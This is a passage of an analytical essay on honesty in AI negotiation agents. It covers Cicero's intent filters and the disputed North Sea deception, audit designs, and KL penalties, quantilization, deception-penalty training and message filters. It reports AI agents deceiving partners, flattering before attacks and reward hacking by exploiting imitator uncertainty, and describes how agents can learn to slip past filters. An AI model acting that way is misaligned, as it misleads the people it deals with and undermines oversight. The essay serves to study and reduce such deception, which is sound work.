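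In a test on 1,013 messages from an early version of the agent, the filter caught 13 of the 20 messages that contradicted their intents (65%) and also rejected 24% of the others. With so few contradictory messages, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. At the measured rates, contradictory messages would fall from about 2% of the model's messages to about 0.9% of those that pass the filter.

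The KL term has a weaker and less reliable effect. Because the anchor depends on the conversation, a promise makes the promised move more probable under τ. If people keep such promises nine times as often as they break them, the penalty gives keeping the promise an advantage of 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this makes Cicero prefer moves consistent with its conversations when several moves have similar values. But in positions where people usually promise support and then attack, the term favors the attack.

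In the developers' simulated games, the honesty controls did not clearly hurt Cicero's performance. Against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged 32.0%, and a version with no intents or message filters averaged 35.5%. The standard errors are nearly 2 points each, so chance could explain the gap. The simulated partners were also a poor test, since they responded mostly to how many messages they received, and removing the filters lets Cicero send more.

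### Messages before an attack

When Cicero plans to attack the recipient, its honest intent can fall outside the dialogue model's training data, as Bakhtin and colleagues observe.

The developers' labeling probably made hostile intents even rarer in that data, because it usually assigned a friendly intent to a friendly lie told before an attack. The hostile intents would have been paired mostly with messages that openly announced or threatened an attack. A model trained on these pairs would tend to reveal a secret plan to attack if given one.

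To limit such leaks, the developers added a value-based filter. The dialogue model writes eight candidate messages, and the planner predicts how the recipient would respond to each and what score Cicero's planned moves would then earn. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero discards the three worst and picks one of the other five at random. The developers set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When expert players compared kept and rejected messages and had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

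Suppose Cicero plans to take the English Channel from England and has these candidates:

- "I'm moving to the Channel this turn." This is honest but lets England defend itself, so the value filter will tend to discard it.
- "I'll stay out of the Channel." This would help the attack, but it makes the planned move look less likely, so the filter that checks messages against the intent should reject it.
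- "Any news from Russia?" This reveals nothing about the Channel and should pass both filters.
- "I'm really glad we're working together." This may also pass, because it doesn't mention a move.

Asking about Russia is ordinary discretion, or grade 2 on the honesty scale that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use for price limits. Praising the partnership just before an attack is closer to grade 1, a misleading claim that isn't strictly false. The value filter can favor such praise, since a reassured England is less likely to defend the Channel. These controls therefore do more to prevent false statements about moves than false impressions of friendship.

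### The league and the claim of honest play

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages in total. It averaged 25.8% of the score in these seven-player games, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

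The players didn't know they were facing a program. The developers concealed this partly to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and partly because they expected people to treat a known program differently. They told all the players afterwards. Nobody identified Cicero during play, though one player mentioned a suspicion in chat after a game. An audit of deception should count this concealment too, although the developers chose it and no penalty on Cicero's policy could have changed it.

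Cicero cooperated somewhat less than people did. Cicero and its partners supported each other's moves an average of 2.6 times per game, counting only moves that were actually made, compared with 3.5 for human players in the same games. The orders Cicero computed before any conversation would have given 2.1, so talking improved its coordination.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Cicero reached human-level performance while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their evidence for honesty is mainly the design of the intents and the tests of whether messages match those intents. They don't report how often Cicero or its opponents broke their word in the league.

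### Premeditated deception and changes of plan

*AI Deception*, a survey of deceptive behavior by AI systems by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), disputes the developers' claim. They argue from game transcripts that Cicero planned deceptions and broke deals. In their main example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England trusted it, Cicero told Germany that they could attack.

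A defender of Cicero could reply that changing plans after making a promise is not lying. Cicero replans after every message, so it may make an honest promise and then break it when another player offers a better deal. This probably explains many of its broken promises.

Park and colleagues answer that a change of plans can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero offered England protection only after making its plan with Germany. The order of the messages supports them, but the transcript doesn't show which moves Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. It may have dropped the joint invasion for a while and returned to it later. Cicero also promised to defend England only if somebody invaded. An intent is a list of planned moves and can't include conditions, so the dialogue model could have written that promise without contradicting its intent.

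A change of plan can also lead to deception. Suppose Cicero promises England support, then decides to attack and writes "Good luck this turn!" The promise was honest when Cicero made it, but England is still relying on it. If the new message is meant to keep England from defending itself, it is deceptive even though it contains no false statement. If Cicero attacks without writing anything more, it breaks its promise but sends no deceptive message. England loses territory in both cases, so an audit should count both, but separately.

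### Twenty-four games with people

*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, the independent assessment of Cicero, provides rates for comparison from 24 games with two to four people each, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. Copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The people knew that some of their opponents were programs, but not which ones. Before each negotiation they entered their planned moves, and they marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies. Cicero won 20 of the games.

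The researchers measured broken commitments and persuasion automatically. They counted a commitment as broken when a player stated or agreed to a move and then didn't order it. They counted persuasion when a player suggested a move that another player had not planned but then made. To detect both, a program translated the messages into a structured form and compared the moves in them with the players' orders.

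| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

Per message, Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to one another. It also persuaded people about half as often as they persuaded one another, although Cicero and people both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. The researchers conclude that people are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero.

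Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people per message, but nearly as often per seat. It broke 130 commitments, or 1.3 per seat in each game, and people broke 98, or 1.4 per seat. Cicero wrote about 205 messages per seat, and people wrote about 107. An agent can lower its rate per message by sending more messages. A better denominator would be the number of promises, which the paper doesn't report.

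The detector also makes many mistakes. Experts judged 28 of 4,792 messages to be lies. The detector found 20 of these and wrongly flagged 19 honest messages, about 0.4% of the honest ones, giving a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71. If it wrongly flagged messages from Cicero and from people equally often, false alarms would account for about half of Cicero's 0.8% and a smaller part of the people's rate, so Cicero's rate of lying would be even lower relative to people's. But Cicero writes differently from people, and the paper doesn't give separate error rates for the two.

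The detector works only on moves. When a human playing Italy falsely agreed to an alliance with Cicero, playing Turkey, the detector found nothing, because an alliance isn't a move. It would also miss Cicero's friendly words before an attack. The definition also counts every unannounced change of plan as deception, even without deceptive intent, because the researchers say it changes what the listener believes and does. They recorded Cicero's intents but used them to measure persuasion, and compared commitments only with the final orders. The 53 cases therefore don't show how many of Cicero's promises were false when it wrote them.

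Human players labeled 273 of their own messages to Cicero (about 5.3%) and 45 of those to other people (about 2.0%) as lies. They seem to have lied more readily to players they took to be programs, and the researchers suggest this was because they believed Cicero holds no grudges. The rate of lying between people is therefore the better baseline for judging an agent whose partners think it is human.

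People also suspected Cicero more than it deserved on these measures. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. Their suspicions were very weak evidence of lying. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, only five were lies by the sender's own label, and random guessing would have found about three. Asking people whether an agent seemed honest is therefore a poor substitute for checking its messages against its plans.

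The results provide even less evidence about aggression. The researchers' annotation scheme has a label for threatening, but they don't report how often Cicero or people made threats.

### What three experts thought of Diplodocus

The evidence about Diplodocus's conduct comes from expert opinion. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three Diplomacy experts to review games by the four agents in their human tournament. Each expert received seven games per agent, one for each starting country. The experts didn't know which agent was which, and no two of them saw the same games. They answered questions about each agent's strength and ability to cooperate.

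| Agent | Expert 1 on cooperation | Expert 2 on cooperation | Expert 3 on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Pretty good | Poor | Good |
| Diplodocus-High | Low | Very strong in one game, but fought everyone in others | Good |
| BRBot | Signals constantly, with limited effect | Poor | Poor |
| DORA | Tries, but misjudges people | Poor | Middling to poor |

When asked which agent they would most like to cooperate with, the first and third experts chose Diplodocus-Low and the second chose Diplodocus-High. The first expert least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High, which seemed "very much in it for itself". The second praised Diplodocus-High for its restraint, because it let a weak ally survive when its units could easily have taken adjacent centers.

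The experts were not asked about aggression, but some brought it up. The first expert thought Diplodocus-Low sometimes played too aggressively for a tournament, particularly as Austria. This expert also thought it reconsidered its alliances every turn, which undid some of its good work with partners. The third expert found that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance even to a player who was attacking it.

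BRBot, which trained as a best response to cloned human play, offered help to nearly every other player at once. The first expert found this "a little duplicitous", since it would still stab them when it had the chance. An agent can thus mislead people through its orders alone, because an order to support someone's unit signals friendship. If the agent supports everyone but attacks whoever is weakest, it misleads at least one of them.

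DORA, which learned without human data, drew the harshest comments. Playing as France, it once attacked Italy, its only ally, and the third expert complained that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. This aggression was also bad play, so human data may have made the other agents less aggressive simply by teaching them how people respond to attacks.

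None of this shows what a stronger penalty would do, because both versions of Diplodocus play with the same λ after the first turn. The experts may have disagreed partly because they saw different games. A count of how often each agent attacked a player it had recently supported, compared with how often people did so in similar positions, would have been more informative than a general impression of cooperation.

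### How to audit an anchored negotiator

An auditor should define each behavior before looking at any results, because the same transcript can yield very different rates under different definitions. The auditor should separately count false promises, misleading statements, silence about a plan, broken commitments, threats and attacks on allies. The denominator for each rate should also be chosen in advance. For false promises it could be all promises, and for attacks on allies it could be all the turns in which an ally was open to attack.

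The agent should then save its current plan beside every message, with the time. Together with the final orders, this record separates cases that a transcript alone would mix up:

| Plan when the agent promised | Final move | Later messages to the partner | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | Keeps it | Any | Kept promise |
| Break the promise | Breaks it | Any | False promise |
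| Break the promise | Keeps it | Any | False when written, later kept |
| Keep the promise | Breaks it | Announce the change | Open change of plan |
| Keep the promise | Breaks it | None | Silent broken commitment |
| Keep the promise | Breaks it | Reassure the partner after the change | Deception after a change of plan |

Such a record would make the North Sea dispute much easier to settle. Many negotiation agents have no separate planner, but an auditor can still check some of their claims, such as a buyer's stated price limit, against the information they were given. To check promises, the auditor could have the agent commit to its next offer in a structured field before it writes the message.

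People should face the same situations as the agent. In the 24 games, Cicero usually finished ahead of the human players, so it had different opportunities for betrayal than they did. A fairer test would have both people and the agent continue from positions in recorded games, with the conversations so far included. The people would enter their plans before negotiating, as the players in the 24 games did, and update them whenever they changed their minds. Their partners shouldn't know who is a program, because people treat programs differently. Raters who also don't know who is a program could then label the messages, and the auditor should report the raters' error rates separately for human and agent messages.

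This shows whether the agent stays near the human rate, but not whether the anchor keeps it there. To test that, the auditor needs the same agent with λ = 0. For Cicero, the auditor should change only the λ of 0.003 used in choosing its own moves, and leave the predictions of other players, the value network, the intents and the filters as they are. Comparing another two versions, with and without the intents and filters, would show how much of the honesty comes from those controls instead of the penalty.

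Neither the Cicero paper nor the later assessment includes this comparison. Bakhtin and colleagues tested Cicero without dialogue, without intents, without the nonsense filters, and with a different value network, but never with λ = 0. They also measured scores, not honesty. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* compares Cicero with people at a single setting of λ. So the published rates of broken commitments can't show how much the KL penalty contributed.

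A first version of the test would take little work because it needs no new games. Cicero calculates an expected score and an anchor probability for each of its candidate orders. If a developer saves these numbers, a short program can find the orders Cicero would have chosen at λ = 0 in each recorded position and count how many attack a player Cicero had promised to help. Because the penalty is so small, setting λ to 0 may only rarely change the choice.

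The full test needs new conversations, because a different plan leads to different messages and replies. If one version breaks its commitments in 1% of its messages and another in 0.5%, the auditor would need about 4,700 messages from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate Cicero sent messages in the 24 games, that is about 23 games per version. The real number would be higher, because messages from the same game are not independent and the detector would mislabel some of them.

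## When a tactic survives the penalty: causes and added safeguards

If an audit finds that an anchored agent still threatens or bluffs more than its designer will accept, there are four likely causes. They are worth checking in order, because raising λ fixes only one.

The anchor may already use the tactic. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) notes that KL-regularized training preserves the anchor's behavior while shifting it toward higher reward. An agent that bluffs 15% of the time where people bluff 15% of the time is therefore working as designed. The designer should compare the agent with the anchor in the same situations, and the anchor with people. If the anchor is a general-purpose assistant instead of a human clone, its rate of using the tactic may be far from people's even before training.

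If the agent uses the tactic much more often than the anchor does, λ may be too small for the reward scale. In the earlier example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 raised the threat rate from 16% to 69%. Retraining with a much larger λ tests this explanation, because the agent's rate should then fall toward the anchor's.

If the penalty hardly changes how often the agent uses the tactic, it is probably acting on the wrong part of the agent. Cicero's planner penalizes unusual orders, so no value of λ there would directly stop the dialogue model from flattering a player it is about to attack. The designer can calculate the divergence from human behavior separately for moves, offers and wording. The penalty will barely discourage a tactic that adds almost nothing to any of the three.

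The agent may also be in a situation that the human records don't cover, such as bargaining over unfamiliar goods or with another program. The clone's probabilities are then guesses. A rough check is to train several clones on different halves of the records. If one gives a threat a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 8%, the records aren't enough to establish how often people would make that threat in that situation.

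### One decisive message in a long conversation

Suppose 1% of people would invent a rival buyer at the decisive moment of a negotiation. An agent that always does so, and otherwise behaves as people do, has a KL divergence from human behavior of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the agent writes 2,000 tokens in the conversation, this averages 0.0023 nats per token, which is easy to overlook in a training log.

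The averaging does no harm if the training penalty is based on the total divergence. At λ = 0.04, the lie then reduces the reward by about 0.18 units, however long the conversation is. But a developer who stops training when the divergence reaches 0.01 nats per token has allowed 20 nats over 2,000 tokens, enough for four such lies. This limit allows more total divergence in longer conversations, although a single lie may determine the price.

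The KL penalty for the lie is even smaller if its timing doesn't matter. If each human message has an independent 1% chance of containing the lie, about 18% of 20-message conversations will contain it at least once. An agent that imitates only those conversations always lies at least once, and its total divergence is −ln 0.18, or 1.7 nats.

### When the clone is unsure what people would do

The KL penalty measures the agent's distance from the clone, so it misses any way the clone itself differs from people. Like the supervised updates in Deal or No Deal, behavioral cloning only weakly discourages things that people never do. Suppose people never threaten to publish a partner's secrets, but the clone does 0.5% of the time. An agent that copies the clone exactly incurs no penalty, even though its KL divergence from people is infinite.

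In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argue that a capable agent could exploit this gap. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions it has never seen people take, because it can't rule them out. An agent trained for reward can find those actions and take them more often. They expect the problem to be worst for simple behaviors, which an imitator that favors simple explanations is especially unlikely to rule out. They also show that policies with nearly maximal reward can be simple to describe, for example "do whatever earns the most."

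The proof uses an idealized imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the human data, halving the weight for each extra bit needed to write the explanation down. For every explanation that fits the data, another makes the same predictions until some event occurs, then predicts reward-seeking behavior. If the event never occurs in the data, both explanations fit equally well, so the second keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the event and the switch.

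In a negotiation, the switch might be "bargain as people do until someone makes an offer in a new currency, then do whatever earns the most". If describing it takes 20 extra bits, following it adds at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats, to the agent's total KL divergence, no matter how long the agent then pursues reward. More human data rules out particular events as triggers by including them, but new events keep occurring, and the researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

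The argument assumes an idealized imitator that no computer can run, and an agent clever enough to find the high-reward policy and recognize a suitable event. It also assumes that near-maximal reward is bad, for instance because the best score comes from a flaw in the scoring. The theorem proves that a high-reward policy with a small KL penalty exists, but not that training will find it.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy served as the reference, another played a student, and the agent learned to play the teacher. A small classifier scored the positivity of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. A constant per-token penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a good strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning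 anything. The researchers instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the entire 256-token conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence produced a steady reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of the budget early to establish the silence. Silence was then the likely continuation, so maintaining it added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher established the silence only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

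A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce a conversation that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They did not measure this, but if they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitates them. The experiment also had only a few runs, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat run because the agent had learned too little. They say the experiment confirms that an agent can redirect an imitator toward simple behavior with a small KL budget, but not that the highest-reward behavior is generally simple.

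A defender of the KL penalty could reply that real clones are not ideal Bayesian reasoners. The researchers agree, but argue that if such careful reasoning fails, people should be wary as real predictors become more careful. A defender could also reply that negotiations are short and their rewards limited. At λ = 1, the penalty for a 14-nat switch is 14 points, which is more than anyone can win in a game scored out of 10. At λ = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.014 points, so this defense fails. How much the argument matters here depends on how many nats a harmful switch requires in a negotiation agent, which is still an open question.

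Replacing the KL divergence with another measure wouldn't necessarily help. A limit on total variation distance, for example, restricts how much probability the agent can move from some actions to others. If the limit were 10 percentage points, the agent could use the highest-reward tactic 10% of the time even if people, and a perfect model of them, never used it. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action the anchor gives zero probability.

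Their proposal is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the humans gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. Suppose three plausible models differ as follows.

| Opening | Clone A | Clone B | Clone C | Pessimistic anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest offer | 80% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Bluff | 15% | 9% | 30% | 9% |
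| Threat | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 21% |

If one of the plausible models is correct, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this anchor also stays within that budget of real human behavior. In the ideal version, requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute that version efficiently, and the researchers hesitate to endorse a few clones as a substitute where a mistake could be catastrophic. The method also protects only against things people don't do. For example, if every clone predicts that people bluff 15% of the time, the pessimistic anchor also allows bluffing at that rate.

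### What each remedy does to a threat

In the earlier three-tactic example, people make an honest offer 80% of the time, bluff 15% and threaten 5%, and these openings earn 5, 6 and 6.5 points. The table shows how often the agent would threaten and bluff with different safeguards, for two starting values of λ.

| Safeguard | Threats, λ = 1 | Bluffs, λ = 1 | Threats, λ = 0.25 | Bluffs, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
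| None | 16% | 28% | 69% | 28% |
| Raise λ to 10 | 6% | 16% | 6% | 16% |
| Delete all threats from the anchor | 0% | 34% | 0% | 91% |
| Delete 95% of threats from the anchor | 1% | 33% | 10% | 82% |
| Cap every tactic at twice its human rate | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Subtract 2 points for every threat | 2% | 33% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Block 90% of threats before sending | 2% | 33% | 18% | 74% |

Every safeguard aimed only at threats makes the agent bluff more. Raising λ keeps both threats and bluffs near their human rates, but the agent loses most of what it gained from training.

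### Deleting a tactic from the anchor

If the anchor gives threats zero probability, the agent never threatens, whatever the reward. At λ = 1, this lowers its average payoff from 5.52 to 5.34 points. The designer has to set the probability to zero explicitly. Removing threats from the training records isn't enough, because a neural network normally gives every possible message some small probability.

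Removing threats from the anchor is easy with a fixed list of dialogue acts but hard with free text, where "it would be a shame if your other suppliers heard about this" contains no forbidden word. Any threats the designer misses stay in the anchor, and the reward amplifies them. In the table, deleting 95% of threats lowers their rate in the human data to 0.25%, but at λ = 0.25 the agent uses the surviving threats 10% of the time, twice as often as people make threats of any kind.

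False statements are even harder to remove from the anchor, because the same sentence may be true in one negotiation and false in the next. The anchor can assign zero probability to a lie only if its input includes the relevant facts.

### Capping how far a tactic can exceed its human rate

Jessica Taylor's quantilization, published in 2016, limits how often an agent can take each action. A q-quantilizer ranks human actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people take them. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that it therefore never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as people do.

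With q = 0.5, the top half of human openings consists of all the threats (5% of all human openings), all the bluffs (15%) and some of the honest offers (30%). Doubling these shares gives 10% threats, 30% bluffs and 60% honest offers, with an average payoff of 5.45 points. A KL penalty that also holds threats at 10% gives fewer bluffs (22%) and a slightly lower average payoff (5.37).

The cap holds even if the agent badly overestimates a tactic's payoff. Under a KL penalty, a large enough error can lead the agent to make a threat in every negotiation, even if people make it only once in 1,000. With a cap of two, the agent could make that threat at most twice in 1,000.

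The same reasoning limits harm that the reward doesn't measure. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the human behavior it draws on. If people's bluffs and threats do $1 of unmeasured damage per negotiation on average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most $10 on average and a 0.5-quantilizer at most $2.

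This guarantee holds only if the reward leaves out harms but not benefits. If honest offers bring goodwill that the reward ignores, the goodwill in the human records could mask serious damage from threats, making average human behavior look harmless. Carey shows that if the uncounted benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

His experiments had mixed results. He gave agents a flawed reward in three simple control tasks and games, and built quantilizers by cloning only the demonstrations that scored highest on that reward. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents trained on the flawed reward alone, which exploited its flaws. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, in which a simulated robot hops forward, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of these was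 a pinball game covered by a theoretical guarantee.

A cap also has to cover the whole conversation, because increases at each turn multiply. If the agent can double an action's human probability at each of ten turns, it can make a particular ten-turn sequence 1,024 times as likely. The cap also depends on the clone's estimate of the human rate, which can be wrong. If the clone assigns a 0.5% probability to a tactic people never use, a cap of two lets the agent use it up to 1% of the time.

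### Penalizing deception in the reward

A designer can also lower a tactic's payoff directly. Unlike raising λ, this can make the agent use the tactic less often than humans do. In the table, subtracting 2 points for each threat reduces the payoff of threatening from 6.5 to 4.5, and the threat rate at λ = 1 drops to about 2%. If the detector catches only half the threats at random, the average deduction is 1 point and the agent still threatens 6% of the time.

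Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, apply this idea to deception. Their measure, belief misalignment, doesn't ask whether each sentence is false. It compares the listener's beliefs with the facts before and after the conversation:

(1/n) × (‖facts − beliefs after‖ − ‖facts − beliefs before‖),

where n is the number of messages the speaker sent and ‖·‖ adds up the errors over all the facts. A language model estimates the beliefs. Suppose a buyer is wrong about one of a house's five features at the start and about four after six messages from the seller. The score is (4 − 1)/6, or 0.5. If the seller corrects mistakes instead, the score is negative.

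Belief misalignment can detect misleading statements that aren't false. In one example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the support agent describes "a streamlined interface that supports a fluid workflow". The laptop has no touchscreen, but the customer comes to believe it does. Counting deceptive statements gave this conversation a score of 0, while belief misalignment was 0.6. When twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deception, belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the count of deceptive statements.

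The researchers tested eight language models on four tasks: selling a house viewing, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and playing Deal or No Deal. Across the tasks, the models were deceptive in about 26% of turns even without being told to deceive. In Deal or No Deal, their average misalignment ranged from 0.11 to 0.48. Telling a model to lie usually raised its misalignment, while telling it to maximize its points at all costs lowered it, perhaps because a clear goal left less room for misleading talk.

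They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive less, using about 9,700 dialogue pairs from the house-viewing task, in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The buyer decides based on what the seller says about the house's size, garage, neighborhood, basement and backyard. They didn't run this training on Deal or No Deal, so the results apply to a sales pitch, not to dividing goods.

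| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no further training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised training, filtered | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, trained for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, trained for both goals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, trained against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

(KTO is a training method that learns from examples labeled good or bad.)

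Training with PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6%, from 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.11. Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice, but a loss of that size would probably matter to a business. Training for honesty may not have caused the loss, however, because the KTO model trained only for task reward also scored 0.40. Something else about the training may have lowered the reward. Filtered supervised training roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward, which makes it more attractive to a designer who has to protect payoff.

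The 77.6% is a reduction in the deception score, not in the number of lies. Raw scores in the house task mostly ran from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear, a seller who left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score about 0.67, and even a score of 0.49 would mean that buyers ended up slightly better informed on average.

Belief misalignment has other weaknesses as a reward. If a skeptical listener ignores a lie, the speaker scores as honest. A truthful statement can be penalized if the listener draws the wrong conclusion, as when a buyer hears that a house has many bathrooms and assumes it has many bedrooms. An agent could also learn to exploit mistakes in the model that estimates beliefs, just as the Deal or No Deal agents exploited partners that gave in too easily. The measure also doesn't discourage sincere threats, because believing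 one makes the partner's beliefs more accurate.

Prompting a model to be truthful is easier but unreliable. On the house task, such a prompt raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama from 0.68 to 0.75 but lowered Gemma's from 0.40 to 0.33.

### Filtering messages

A filter checks each message the agent drafts and requests another if the message breaks a rule. This works best when the agent rarely breaks the rules in its drafts. A filter that blocks 90% of threats leaves threats in 2% of sent messages if the agent threatens in 16% of its drafts, but in 18% if it threatens in 69% of them.

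Cicero's filter for messages that contradict its plans missed about a third of those messages and rejected about a quarter of acceptable ones. Filters also have trouble with misleading statements that contain no checkable falsehood. In one negotiation that Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe, a rice seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". A rule against false claims about the limit would allow this. Partners may well believe such statements. In negotiations like this one, where only one side knew the other's limit, the models on the uninformed side averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 on a credulity scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

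If the filter also operates during training, the agent earns reward for messages that get past it and can learn to write threats the filter doesn't detect. Adding the filter only after training avoids this. But neither arrangement changes the agent's plans, so an agent that can't send a false promise may still attack without sending a message.

### Partners who know the agent's limits

Partners can adapt to an agent that never bluffs or threatens. Suppose a seller's agent may never lie about its lowest price, and a buyer asks, "Would you take $80?" If the agent says no when that is true and changes the subject otherwise, the buyer will soon learn that a change of subject means yes. To keep its lowest price hidden, the agent has to decline all such questions, even when a truthful no would help it.

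Threats can also deter bad conduct. Suppose a partner who breaks a promise gains 2 points if the agent lets it go and has a net loss of 10 if the agent retaliates. The partner then benefits on average from breaking the promise only if the agent retaliates less than one time in six. If people retaliate half the time, a human-like agent gives partners good reason to keep their word. Deleting every hostile response from the agent removes that reason.

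The designer can remove threats that demand new concessions and have the agent announce responses to broken promises about as often as humans do. Often the agent won't need to announce a response, because it can refuse to trade with that partner again. Refusing is firm without being a threat, and it still discourages cheating if the partner wants to trade again.
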